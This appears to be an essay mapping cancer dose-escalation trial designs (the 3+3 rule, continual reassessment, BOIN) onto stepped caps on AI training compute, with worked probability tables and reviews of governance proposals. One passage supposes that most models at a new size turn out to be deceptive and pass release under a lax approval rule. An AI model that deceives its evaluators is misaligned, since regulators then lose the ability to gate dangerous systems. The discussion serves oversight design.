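# Dose-escalation trial designs as models for raising AI training compute in steps

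## Phase I trials and stepped compute increases

A dose-escalation trial tests how much of a new drug people can tolerate. Doctors give a small group of patients a low dose, watch for serious side effects, and raise the dose if few enough occur. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence work in a similar way. A regulator would cap the computation developers may use to train a model, test the models trained under the cap, and raise it only if the tests go well. Cancer researchers have worked for decades on how large the steps should be, how many patients to watch at each one, and when to stop. People who write about AI regulation have mostly left those details open, and they may be able to borrow from this work.

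### What a phase I trial is for

A phase I trial is the first test of a drug in people. Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu (2009) explain in *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* that in oncology these trials are small, have no comparison group, and enrol patients whose cancers have progressed despite standard treatment but who are otherwise in good condition. A main aim is to choose a dose for phase II, when researchers test whether the drug works.

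When a phase I trial begins, nobody knows how the human body will respond to the drug. Investigators use toxicology results from animals to extrapolate a starting dose they consider safe. They also fix a series of higher *dose levels* in advance. The patients who receive the same dose level form a *cohort*, often of three people.

Investigators watch for a *dose-limiting toxicity*, or DLT, which is a side effect so severe or so hard to reverse that it counts against raising the dose. The trial's protocol defines DLTs before the trial starts, typically with a standard grading scale and for the first cycle of treatment only. Since cancer drugs are expected to cause some DLTs, investigators accept a *target toxicity rate*, usually between 20 and 33 percent of patients, and look for the *maximum tolerated dose*, or MTD. In American trials, this is the highest dose level at which no more than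 33 percent of patients have a DLT. In Europe and Japan, the term has meant the lowest level at which at least 33 percent do, which Le Tourneau and colleagues call a misnomer because patients do not tolerate that dose. From here on, MTD has the American meaning, except in trials guided by a statistical model, where it is the dose whose DLT rate is closest to the target.

Suppose a drug has five dose levels, and the true chances of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) at each are 2, 5, 12, 28 and 50 percent. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is then the fourth level. The investigators don't know these percentages, so they must decide whether to raise the dose based on results such as a DLT in none or one of three patients. The 3+3 design applies a fixed rule to the number of patients with DLTs at the current level, while the continual reassessment method uses every result so far to update a model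 of dose and toxicity.

Phase I trials start at a low dose, so the first few levels may contain too little of the drug to help the patients, who are seriously ill and whom standard treatment has failed. The central conflict of every phase I design is that raising the dose slowly gives many patients a useless treatment, while raising it quickly poisons some of them. A slow increase can take many steps. Le Tourneau and colleagues list the first human trials of 25 cancer drugs that American regulators later approved. The temozolomide trial tested 15 dose levels in 51 patients, and the paclitaxel trial tested 11 in 34. The researchers also note that few patients in the traditional 3+3 design receive a dose at or near the one the trial recommends.

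Dose escalation rests on the assumption that benefit and harm both rise with the dose. That is a fair assumption for the older cytotoxic drugs, which kill dividing cells, and all 14 trials of such drugs on the list stopped because of toxicity. It is less reliable for targeted drugs, which are aimed at a particular molecule and may work at doses that cause little harm. Of the 11 trials of targeted drugs, five stopped because of toxicity, five because of measurements of the drug's concentration in the body or its effect on the target, and one for a reason the list doesn't give. Raising the dose until it harms people is a poor way to find the best dose of a drug whose benefits level off early.

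### Compute as the dose

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which would take about 53,000 such chips a week at that speed. Exceeding this threshold brings duties to notify, evaluate and report, but does not make the training run illegal.

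A regulator worried about what a model can do would cap training compute mainly because no one can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, and that an outsider such as the chip supplier can verify it without learning trade secrets. Evading the cap by using less compute is also somewhat self-defeating, because it generally produces a less capable model. In these respects compute is much like a drug dose, which a pharmacist can measure before a patient takes it.

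It is less clear which compute should be counted. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the single large run that produces the basic model. They argue that later refinement usually adds only about 1 percent more compute and that developers repeat it too often for anyone to keep re-measuring. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, which accompany a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, count nearly everything, including data preparation, fine-tuning and, where a small model learned from a larger one, the training of the larger model. The difference matters more for a cap than for a reporting threshold. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so a developer could obey the cap and still take a larger step in capability than the regulator intended.

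Better methods cause a similar problem over time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If the trend holds, a cap fixed at 10^25 FLOP would after two years allow a model that would have needed 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, much as if a pill got stronger while its labelled dose stayed the same. Researchers therefore use the term *effective compute* for training compute adjusted upward to account for more efficient methods. Heim and Koessler agree that effective compute tracks risk better than a raw count, but they think it is much harder to measure, and compute was chosen because it is easy to measure.

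They conclude from this that compute thresholds should serve as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look, and that evaluations of those models should then inform what developers have to do. A stepped cap relies on compute for more than filtering, so it needs an *evaluation gate*, a set of tests that must come out well before a larger training run may start. Versions of the idea are common. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends formal checkpoints where a project must present a safety case, a reasoned argument that its system is safe enough, before entering the next stage of development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests risk assessments and pre-approvals tied to compute, along with gates on the release of models. A gate on release would come too late if training the model were itself dangerous.

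### Proposals that raise the limit in steps

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, an online essay, proposes the scheme that looks most like a trial protocol. It puts every company training cutting-edge models on one calendar. Before a run, the company files a plan with the regulator describing how it expects the model to behave and what would make it halt the training. On 1 January the regulator raises the size limit and the registered runs begin. All models that arrive by 30 June are treated as arriving at the same time, so no company gains by cutting corners to finish in a month. The regulator then has six months to run its own tests, some of them perhaps secret, and rival firms may get limited access to try to provoke unsafe behaviour. Models that pass can go on sale from 31 December, and safety researchers get a year to study them and build new tests. If no model of the new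 size passes, the regulator postpones the next increase until some do. Models two or three generations old are no longer regulated.

The rolling plan has the structure of a phase I trial, with a group of models at each level and a gate between levels. But its rule for moving up is far more permissive than any in oncology. A few harms are enough to stop a phase I trial, while the plan, as written, needs only one approval to continue. If ten companies trained models at the new size and nine of those models turned out to be deceptive, the tenth company's success would keep the whole industry on schedule.

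The plan also assumes that each step is small enough for tests designed around one generation of models to be a good guide to the next. The author doesn't specify how fast the calendar should move or how to define the thresholds, and lists several problems without solving them, including models that improve after training and dangerous models that need little compute. When a reader objected that the plan does not regulate algorithms, the author agreed, replying that regulators could probably control compute and run established tests but might not recognise a new algorithmic advance that called for evaluation, and that algorithms have no natural scale from small to large. This reply seems right, and it is probably the best short argument for capping compute despite everything in the previous section.

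The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and published in July 2026, proposes a much more ambitious scheme. It is a year-by-year scenario that the project recommends rather than predicts. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. They first halt new training runs while they arrange to inspect each other's data centres. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time and rate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. They stop in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and have those AIs work on making later systems safe. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from the same month, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, says that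 developers will probably have to halt and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different architecture.

The steps in Plan A are therefore steps in capability, reached mainly by adding training compute. The governments hold back new algorithms and let computing power grow, so most of the improvement comes from compute. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that the total stock of compute grows roughly a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040, though the largest single training run need not grow at the same rate. With plenty of compute, developers can use large models whose written reasoning people can still read, whereas a smaller and cleverer model might reason in a form that nobody can follow. Keeping algorithms nearly constant also makes it easier to treat compute as a dose,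 because a given amount of compute continues to have about the same effect, and raw and effective compute stay close together.

Forethought objects that the chips would remain if the deal collapsed, and that a renewed race to superintelligence would then go much faster than it would have without a deal. The essay leans towards instead starting by freezing hardware and slowly allowing better software. That would also be escalation in steps, but regulators cannot easily measure software progress.

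Unlike every trial protocol, Plan A has no written rule for escalation. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, criticizes the scenario for leaving decisions about what to permit to bargaining and threats between the two presidents. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that muddling through case by case, with all research in the open, would still be a great improvement on the present.

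Two other proposals start with a ban on training above a compute limit, which could change later. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The parties could change these thresholds, and might lift the restrictions once alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, had a track record of success over years. Keep the Future Human sets a limit a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, which an international agency could lower to make up for better algorithms or raise if it judged that to be safe. The lower of the two limits is below the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use in 2025. Drug developers also disagree about starting doses, but they have animal data to help them choose.

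### A provisional set of correspondences

These writers compare their proposals to drug regulation only in general terms, if at all. *Rolling Thresholds*, for instance, likens its regulator to the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves a drug and then leaves doctors free to prescribe it for other uses. No published work appears to map the 3+3 design or the continual reassessment method onto training compute. The pairings in the table are therefore original conjectures, still to be tested, and none of the works named above proposes them as a set. The right-hand column gives a condition each pairing would have to meet.

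| Trial notion | Candidate in compute governance | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Training compute, or effective compute where regulators can estimate it | Danger rises with compute regularly enough for one to stand in for the other |
| Starting dose | The first cap | Evidence from existing models shows that training at this size is safe |
| Dose level | The largest training run allowed in a given period | Developers cannot gain a whole level by methods that the cap leaves out |
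| Patient | One newly trained model under test | Harm shows up in the model tested, as it does in a patient |
| Cohort | The models that developers train under the same cap | Several models built in similar ways amount to more than one observation |
| Dose-limiting toxicity | A test result, named in advance, that blocks the next increase | Tests reveal a danger before it does serious damage |
| Target toxicity rate | An accepted frequency of such results | Some rate above zero is tolerable |
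| Maximum tolerated dose | The largest training run whose dangers current safeguards can contain | The limit stays put long enough for regulators to find it |
| Escalation rule | The evaluation gate, with a stated rule for raising, holding or lowering the cap | Regulators commit to the rule beforehand and keep to it |
| Dose too low to help | A cap that withholds useful AI without making anyone safer | Delay has real costs, and someone can estimate them |

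## The 3+3 design

Cancer researchers have run most of their phase I trials using the 3+3 design, named after the groups of three patients treated at each dose. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, trace it to a chapter in the proceedings of a clinical pharmacology course held in Brussels in May 1972. Nobody seems to have derived it from a statistical goal. Storer (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Phase I Clinical Trials*, called the design's development "largely ad hoc". He was one of the first to write the rule down formally and work out how it behaves.

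### The rule

Investigators treat three patients at the starting dose and watch them for a fixed period, usually the first cycle of treatment. The next move depends only on how many of them have a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT):

- If none of the three has a DLT, the next three patients get the next higher dose.
- If one has a DLT, three more patients get the same dose. The dose goes up only if none of these three has a DLT.
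- If two or three have a DLT, the dose goes no higher.

Escalation therefore ends once two of the three or six patients at a dose have had a DLT. Investigators then return to the dose below. If only three patients have received that dose, they treat three more at it. They declare it the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) if no more than one of the six has a DLT. Otherwise they go down another level and repeat the process.

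Not every trial includes this last step. Precision Oncology News' *FDA Guiding Industry to Optimize Cancer Drug Dosing in Precision Oncology Era* describes it as part of the traditional design. In Storer's version, the trial ends, and investigators usually take the stopping dose or the next lower dose as the MTD. Braun (2014) writes in *The current design of oncology phase I clinical trials* that investigators rarely, if ever, return to a lower dose.

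### The chance of moving up

Let p be the true chance that a patient has a DLT at the current dose, and assume that patients react independently of one another. A trial can get past the dose in two ways. All three patients in the first cohort may escape a DLT, which has probability (1 − p)³. Or exactly one of them has a DLT, with probability 3p(1 − p)², and then all three patients in the second cohort escape one, with probability (1 − p)³. The product of those two terms is 3p(1 − p)⁵, so the chance of escalating is

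(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵.

Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology designs*, give the same formula. It produces these values:

| True DLT rate | No DLT in first three | One DLT, then none in three more | Total chance of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.7% | 11.6% | 97.3% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 17.7% | 90.6% |
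| 20% | 51.2% | 19.7% | 70.9% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 15.1% | 49.4% |
| 40% | 21.6% | 9.3% | 30.9% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The chance that a trial escalates past a dose falls slowly as the dose becomes more toxic. At a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) rate of 20 percent, which most oncologists would accept, 29 percent of trials stop escalating. When a dose seriously harms half of all patients, 17 percent of trials still escalate past it.

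A whole trial is a chain of these decisions. Take a drug with five dose levels and true DLT rates of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent. The chance that a trial reaches the fifth level is the product of the chances of passing the first four, 0.973 × 0.906 × 0.709 × 0.494, or about 31 percent. A longer calculation, which includes the return to lower doses, gives the chance that the investigators end up choosing each level as the MTD:

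| Dose level | True DLT rate | Chance that the trial reaches it | Chance that investigators choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 97% | 28% |
| 3 | 20% | 88% | 33% |
| 4 | 30% | 63% | 23% |
| 5 | 50% | 31% | 3% |
| None | | | 3% |

By the American definition, the correct dose is level 4. Fewer than a quarter of trials choose it, about 70 percent choose a lower dose, and only 3 percent choose the dose that is too toxic. Escalation is also wasteful. On average, about 15 patients take part before it stops, and seven of them get one of the two lowest doses.

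Statisticians often call the 3+3 design conservative, which is a fair description of the dose it recommends. But nearly a third of these trials give the fifth dose to at least three patients, and on average half of the patients who get it have a DLT. The investigators learn that the dose is too high by harming patients. The recommended dose matters most for a drug, because many more patients will receive it later, but the overshoot may matter more for compute, because a dangerous model exists once someone has trained it, whatever cap the regulator later sets.

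### What the rule leaves out

Investigators who use the 3+3 design never state a target DLT rate. Many assume it is 33 percent, because two DLTs in six patients end the escalation. Storer also thought most protocols intended 33 percent, but he pointed out that nothing in the design makes a trial stop near that rate or any other. Braun puts the rule's actual target closer to 22 percent. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues put it at roughly 17 to 26 percent when investigators can only raise the dose, and at about 17 percent when they can also lower it. In the example above, the chosen dose has an average DLT rate of 19 percent.

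Even these figures depend on the number and spacing of the dose levels. In *AplusB*, a paper that introduces a free calculator for such designs, Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2016) define the tipping point as the DLT rate at which a trial is equally likely to escalate or not. For the 3+3 design it is 29.7 percent. They work through a case with six levels and true rates of 6, 15, 29, 31, 33 and 35 percent. If the target rate is 33 percent, the fifth level is the correct choice, but investigators have a 4 percent chance of choosing it and most often choose the second. Each level with a rate near 30 percent stops about half of the trials that reach it, so few trials get through three such levels in a row. With fewer levels in that range, more trials would reach the top level with the same drug and the same rule.

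The rule also doesn't use results from other doses. Suppose that at each of the first four levels, one trial saw a DLT in one of six patients, while another saw none in three. The first trial has had four DLTs in 24 patients and the second none in 12. Both would now give three patients the fifth dose, though a doctor who had watched both trials would surely be more nervous about the first.

At the end of a 3+3 trial, investigators still know little about how toxic their chosen dose is. If none of six patients had a DLT at the MTD, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true DLT rate runs from 0 to 46 percent, according to Wheeler and colleagues. If one of six did, it runs from 0.4 to 64 percent. Two DLTs in six patients are enough to reject a dose, and Jaki and colleagues give the interval for that result as 4 to 78 percent. The ranges for acceptable and rejected doses therefore overlap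 heavily, and one patient's outcome can decide whether a dose is rejected. Braun complains, with reason, that investigators draw strong conclusions from very weak evidence.

### How trials have used it

The 3+3 design is still widely used despite its drawbacks. Jaki and colleagues cite a count in which 96.7 percent of phase I cancer trials published in 2007 and 2008 followed it. The share has fallen since, though the surveys cover different kinds of trial and aren't directly comparable. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) found the design in about 74 percent of dose-escalation trials published from 2020 to 2022. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of company-sponsored protocols from 2021 to 2024 in which the figure was 40 percent. Protocols probably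 show current practice better than published results, which appear years after researchers choose a design.

*Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* (Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues, 2012) is the most detailed study of how the rule performs in real trials. It covers 84 first-in-human trials of single targeted cancer drugs, all of which reached a maximum tolerated dose. Investigators used the standard 3+3 design in 41 of the trials (49 percent) and accelerated titration in another 35. Accelerated titration treats one patient per level at first and normally switches to the 3+3 rule once toxicity appears, so the 3+3 rule probably decided when to stop in about nine trials out of ten.

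The 41 standard trials had an average of 44 patients each and tested a median of six dose levels. The MTD averaged nine times the starting dose. About 20 patients per trial received a dose below the MTD and nine received a dose above it. In the six trials guided by a modified continual reassessment method, only four patients per trial received a dose above the MTD. Six trials are too few to prove much, and the researchers call their conclusions hypothesis-generating. They suspect that investigators choose bolder designs when animal studies suggest a wide margin between a useful dose and a harmful one.

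The figure of nine patients above the MTD is odd, because a trial that follows the 3+3 rule strictly will usually have no more than six, all at the dose that ended the escalation. One of the 41 trials had 40. In a few of the 84 trials, investigators lowered the MTD afterwards because toxicities appeared after the observation period had ended. For the rest, Le Tourneau and colleagues say the published reports give no reason why so many patients received these doses. Some investigators seem to have departed from the rule, even though it was short and they had committed to it in a protocol.

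### The requiem and the defence

Paoletti, Ezzalfani and Le Tourneau (2015), in *Statistical controversies in clinical research: requiem for the 3 + 3 design for phase I trials*, argue that the rule is too rigid for modern drugs. Targeted drugs may not need to be given at the MTD at all. Harm may also appear only after several cycles of treatment, but the rule uses only data from the first. Once investigators have chosen an MTD, they commonly treat more patients at that dose, sometimes several hundred, with no rule for responding to bad results. For example, if two of the next eight patients have severe toxicities, the 3+3 design gives investigators no way to decide whether the dose is still acceptable.

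Paoletti and colleagues also point out that a quarter of the cancer drugs registered by American regulators carry a recommended dose different from the one found in phase I. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly all trials used rules of this kind, so there is no comparable figure for drugs tested in another way. They concede that in simulations every method usually picks the correct MTD less than 60 percent of the time, and that small samples and crude measures of harm limit dose finding more than the choice of design does.

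Christophe Le Tourneau, one of the three, had earlier supplied some of the best evidence in the design's defence. In a 2009 survey, he and his colleagues wrote that rule-based designs had for decades found safe doses for drugs that doctors went on to use worldwide. The requiem also grants that the 3+3 design worked reasonably well for chemotherapy. But a list of approved drugs leaves out any that failed because they entered phase II at too low a dose after a cautious trial. In the worked example, choosing too low a dose is by far the most common error.

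Simplicity is a better argument for the 3+3 design. A doctor can apply the rule without a computer or a statistician, and can explain to a patient why the dose went up. Wheeler and colleagues do not particularly recommend the design, but they say it appeals to clinicians because it needs no model of how toxicity rises with dose and its rules prescribe every decision. The design also works well when doctors mistake a symptom of the cancer for a side effect early in the trial, which can slow escalation for a long time under a model-based design. According to *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials*, rule-based trials tend to cause fewer toxicities and sometimes need fewer patients.

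*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* reports an "overwhelming consensus" among statisticians that the 3+3 design is sub-optimal, and Jaki and colleagues say they cannot recommend such methods. The critics have won the argument about finding the right dose, but for years clinicians avoided the alternatives, partly because many saw their models as a black box.

A family of designs that keep the simplicity but drop the arbitrary numbers seems to be changing this. The best known is the Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN. Investigators choose a target DLT rate, and a statistician calculates limits around it before the trial begins. Investigators then compare the share of patients with DLTs at the current dose with those limits, and raise, keep or lower the dose accordingly. Nobody has to fit a model while patients wait. BOIN's share of the protocols from 2021 to 2024 reached 32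 percent, not far behind the 3+3 design. The US Food and Drug Administration endorsed it in 2021 as fit for the purpose of finding an MTD. Riviere and colleagues think the endorsement may have helped, though they say its effect can't be separated from that of easy-to-use software.

### A version for compute

None of the compute proposals described earlier contains a rule of this kind, but it is easy to write one that follows the 3+3 design literally. Before anyone trains a model at a new cap, the regulator publishes a list of blocking results, meaning test results that count against a further increase. Developers then train three models at that cap. If none of them produces a blocking result, the cap goes up. If one does, developers train three more models at the same cap, and it goes up only if none of those three produces a blocking result. If two or more models at that cap produce blocking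 results, the cap returns to the previous level, where the regulator tests further models until it has results from six.

The 3+3 rule would be much stricter than the one-approval rule in *Rolling Thresholds*. Suppose that 90 percent of models at some new size were dangerous, that tests always detected the danger, and that ten companies each trained one model. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one model passed would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. Under the 3+3 rule, the chance of an increase would be about 0.1 percent. It is lower because bad results in the first cohort still count after the second is tested, and the second cohort can only add to the total.

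The number three is much harder to defend, because it is a convention even in oncology. Le Tourneau and colleagues list several alternatives, including a "best of five" rule that also starts with three patients but adds a fourth and fifth after one or two DLTs, and stops escalation only at the third DLT. A dose with a 50 percent DLT rate passes that rule half the time, against 17 percent for the 3+3 design. Choosing the numbers in any such rule involves an implicit judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and those in the 3+3 design suit dying patients who may accept a one-in-five chance of a serious side effect.

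A regulator of AI would presumably accept much less risk than a dose-escalation trial does. If 5 percent of models at a given size were capable of serious damage, the 3+3 rule would approve the next increase 97 percent of the time. The regulator would need to test about 14 models to have an even chance of encountering a dangerous one. That calculation assumes that each model counts as a separate observation, as each patient does, but this is doubtful for models. It is also far easier to find three more patients than three more of the largest training runs in the world.

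Writing the rule in advance avoids these problems. It doesn't depend on the number of models or the accepted rate of harm, and it doesn't require anyone to know how danger rises with compute, which nobody does. It settles the argument before the people involved know whose model has failed. That matters more for compute than for drugs, because the developers and governments that would interpret an ambiguous result are often the ones that most want the next increase. A published rule also lets outsiders see when someone has broken it, although the treatment of patients above the MTD in the 84 trials suggests that people will sometimes break it anyway.

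A regulator could use BOIN as a model for keeping the written rule without the number three. It would first have to state publicly what rate of blocking results it would accept. It could then publish a table showing whether the cap rises, stays or falls for each combination of the number of models tested and the number of blocking results. The table should also cover blocking results found after an increase, when many more people are using the models, because the 3+3 design has no rule for doctors to follow in the equivalent case.

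## The continual reassessment method

The continual reassessment method (CRM) uses results from other doses, which the 3+3 design ignores. After each cohort, a statistician uses all the results so far to update a model of how the chance of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) rises with the dose. The next cohort gets the dose whose estimated DLT rate is closest to the target.

O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher (1990), in *Continual reassessment method*, wanted to bring dose finding closer to the ethics of ordinary medicine, in which a doctor gives each patient the treatment that looks best on current evidence. They argued that the overall shape of the dose-toxicity curve matters little in a phase I trial. Investigators need to find one dose, so a crude model is good enough if it approximates the curve well near that dose.

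### The model

Before the trial starts, clinicians guess the DLT rate at each dose level. This set of guesses is the *skeleton*. Clinicians may draw on animal studies, earlier trials or plain judgement, but each guess must be higher than the one before. If s_i is the guess for dose i, the simplest version of the CRM assumes that the true rate is

p_i = s_i^b,

where b is an unknown positive number. If b is 1, the guesses are exactly right. Since they are all fractions, a b above 1 lowers every rate and a b below 1 raises every rate. A dose with a guessed rate of 25 percent has a true rate of 50 percent if b is 0.5, and about 6 percent if b is 2. The whole curve moves together, so a DLT at one dose changes the estimates for all the others.

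The statistician also needs a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible values of b before any patient has taken the drug. Trials often use a bell curve centred on zero for the logarithm of b. *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models* (James, Symeonides and colleagues, 2021) gives that curve a variance of 1.34, as other published analyses do, though in a slightly different model. In the power model above, the same prior would allow a dose guessed at 25 percent to have a true rate anywhere from practically zero to 87 percent. The prior therefore leaves the drug's overall toxicity almost entirely open, but the skeleton is more restrictive because it fixes how the doses compare with one another. Changing b raises or lowers the estimated rates at all doses together, so the model can't fit a drug that is more toxic than expected only at the top dose.

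After each cohort, the statistician applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each value of b by the probability of the observed results under that value, then rescaling the products so that they add up to 1. The estimated DLT rate at each dose is the average of the rates the model gives for that dose under each value of b, weighted by the new probabilities.

### One update by hand

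As an example, a trial has five doses, with a skeleton of 5, 12, 25, 40 and 55 percent and a target of 25 percent. To keep the arithmetic short, b can only be 0.5, 1 or 2, with prior probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The first three patients get dose 2, one level below the clinicians' guess at the right dose, and one of them has a DLT.

| b | Prior | DLT rate at dose 2 | Chance of one DLT in three | Prior × chance | New probability |
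|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.346 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.120 | 0.279 | 0.139 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.014 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.04 |

The estimate for dose 2 is now 0.43 × 0.346 + 0.53 × 0.120 + 0.04 × 0.014, or about 21 percent. For dose 3 it is 0.43 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.06, or about 35 percent. Dose 2 is closer to the target, so the next cohort also gets dose 2. The same calculation for other results gives these estimates:

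| Dose | Skeleton | Before any patients | No DLT in three | One DLT | Two DLTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8% | 5% | 12% | 18% |
| 2 | 12% | 15% | 11% | 21% | 29% |
| 3 | 25% | 27% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 34% | 49% | 57% |
| 5 | 55% | 54% | 48% | 62% | 69% |

If none of the three patients has a DLT, dose 3 is closest to the target at 21 percent, and the trial moves up. The last column is more worrying because dose 2 is still the closest, at 29 percent, after two DLTs in three patients. The CRM would therefore give dose 2 to the next cohort, whereas the 3+3 design would step down. This is partly because the example allows only three values of b, and even the most pessimistic puts dose 2 at 35 percent. A full bell curve would let the estimate rise further. But the basic rule would still count an estimate slightly above the target as just as good as one slightly below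 it, with no extra caution about harm.

The example also shows how the CRM uses results from earlier doses. Two hypothetical trials have each just treated three patients at dose 3 without a DLT. At dose 2, none of three patients had a DLT in the first trial, and one of six did in the second. The 3+3 design would move both trials to dose 4. Under the CRM, the estimated DLT risks at doses 3 and 4 are 15 and 27 percent in the first trial and 24 and 38 percent in the second, so the first moves up to dose 4 and the second stays at dose 3.

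### Safeguards

The original proposal was too bold for most doctors. It gave the first patient the dose that investigators guessed was the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), and it allowed later jumps over untested levels. *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Oron and Hoff, 2012) describes a trial published in 2004 in which half of the 22 patients had a DLT. After six patients took the third of six doses without a DLT, the investigators jumped straight to the sixth, where three of four patients had one. They then went down to the fourth dose, where five of six patients had a DLT, and back to the third, where three of another six had one. The investigators recommended the third dose, although Oron and Hoff's recalculation shows that the model favoured the second, which no patient had taken.

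Later users have added restrictions to the CRM. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019), a tutorial for clinicians and statisticians, recommends starting at or below the guessed MTD, possibly at the lowest dose, and never skipping a level on the way up. In simulations reported in *A comprehensive comparison of the continual reassessment method to the standard 3+3* (Iasonos, Wilton and colleagues, 2008), the CRM performed about equally well with and without the restriction on skipping levels.

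A third safeguard is *coherence*: the dose must not go up straight after a DLT. In most set-ups this is mathematically guaranteed. Oron and Hoff cite a proof that a one-parameter CRM never makes an incoherent recommendation when the current dose is the model's estimate of the MTD. But a trial that starts low and climbs one level at a time can spend a long while below that estimate, where the guarantee doesn't hold. They describe a trial with 15 levels in which the first 16 patients had no DLTs and the investigators agreed to skip from level 4 to level 7. The next two patients both had DLTs, but the model still recommended level 9. The investigators halted the trial and changed the model, and the revised version recommended level 6, which became the MTD. Starting low is sensible, but it makes an explicit rule against increases straight after a DLT more necessary.

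*Overdose control* addresses the problem of treating doses that are too high and too low as equally bad. Investigators calculate the chance that each dose is too toxic and rule out any dose for which that chance exceeds a limit, often 25 percent. *A hybrid design for dose-finding oncology clinical trials* (Liao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which a dose is too toxic if its DLT rate is above the top of an agreed acceptable range. A stricter version counts a dose as too toxic if its DLT rate is above the target.

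In the worked example, both versions give the same answers if the acceptable range ends at 30 percent. Dose 2 is too toxic only if b is 0.5. Before the trial the chance of that is exactly 25 percent, so dose 2 is only just allowed. After one DLT in three patients the chance is 43 percent, so the next cohort must go down to dose 1, even though the estimated rate at dose 2 is 21 percent, which is below the target. After no DLTs, dose 3 has an 11 percent chance of being too toxic, so the trial can move up to it. The limit would also keep the first of the two trials compared above at dose 3, because dose 4 has a 44 percent chance of being too toxic.

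Setting the limit at 25 percent implies a judgement that an overdose is three times as bad as an equally large underdose, assuming the harm from an error grows in proportion to its size. Someone who thought an overdose was 99 times as bad would set the limit at 1 percent.

The design in Lee and Ji (2025), *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data*, is a recent example of how statisticians combine these rules. It also uses measurements of the drug in each patient's blood, but in its first stage it picks doses as the CRM does. It starts at the lowest dose and never skips a level, even if the model recommends it. Investigators don't raise the dose if the share of patients with DLTs at the current dose is above the target, and they don't lower it if the share is below. But the exclusion rule is much looser than a 25 percent limit. It excludes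 a dose only when there is at least a 95 percent chance that the dose's DLT rate exceeds the target. With a target of 25 percent, two DLTs in three patients would not rule a dose out, because the calculated chance is only 94 percent.

Under a 25 percent limit, investigators need good evidence that a dose is acceptable before they give it to anyone, whereas a 95 percent limit lets them keep using a dose until the evidence against it is very strong.

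### Tables fixed in advance

Interval designs avoid the black box that many clinicians dislike in the CRM. The statistician calculates the dosing decisions beforehand and prints them in a table, and investigators look up the decision for the numbers of patients and DLTs at the current dose.

With a target DLT rate of 25 percent, the usual settings of the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) treat a rate of 15 percent as clearly too low and one of 35 percent as clearly too high. The boundaries for the observed rate that make a wrong decision least likely are then 19.7 and 29.8 percent. The trial would therefore raise the dose if one of nine patients had a DLT, keep it the same if two did and lower it if three did.

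The designs already disagree after the first cohort. This table shows where the next three patients in the worked example would go:

| DLTs in three patients at dose 2 | 3+3 | Basic CRM | CRM with 25% overdose limit | BOIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dose 3 | Dose 3 | Dose 3 | Dose 3 |
| 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 2 | Dose 1 | Dose 1 |
| 2 | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 1 | Dose 1 |
| 3 | Dose 1 | Dose 1 | Dose 1 | Dose 1 |

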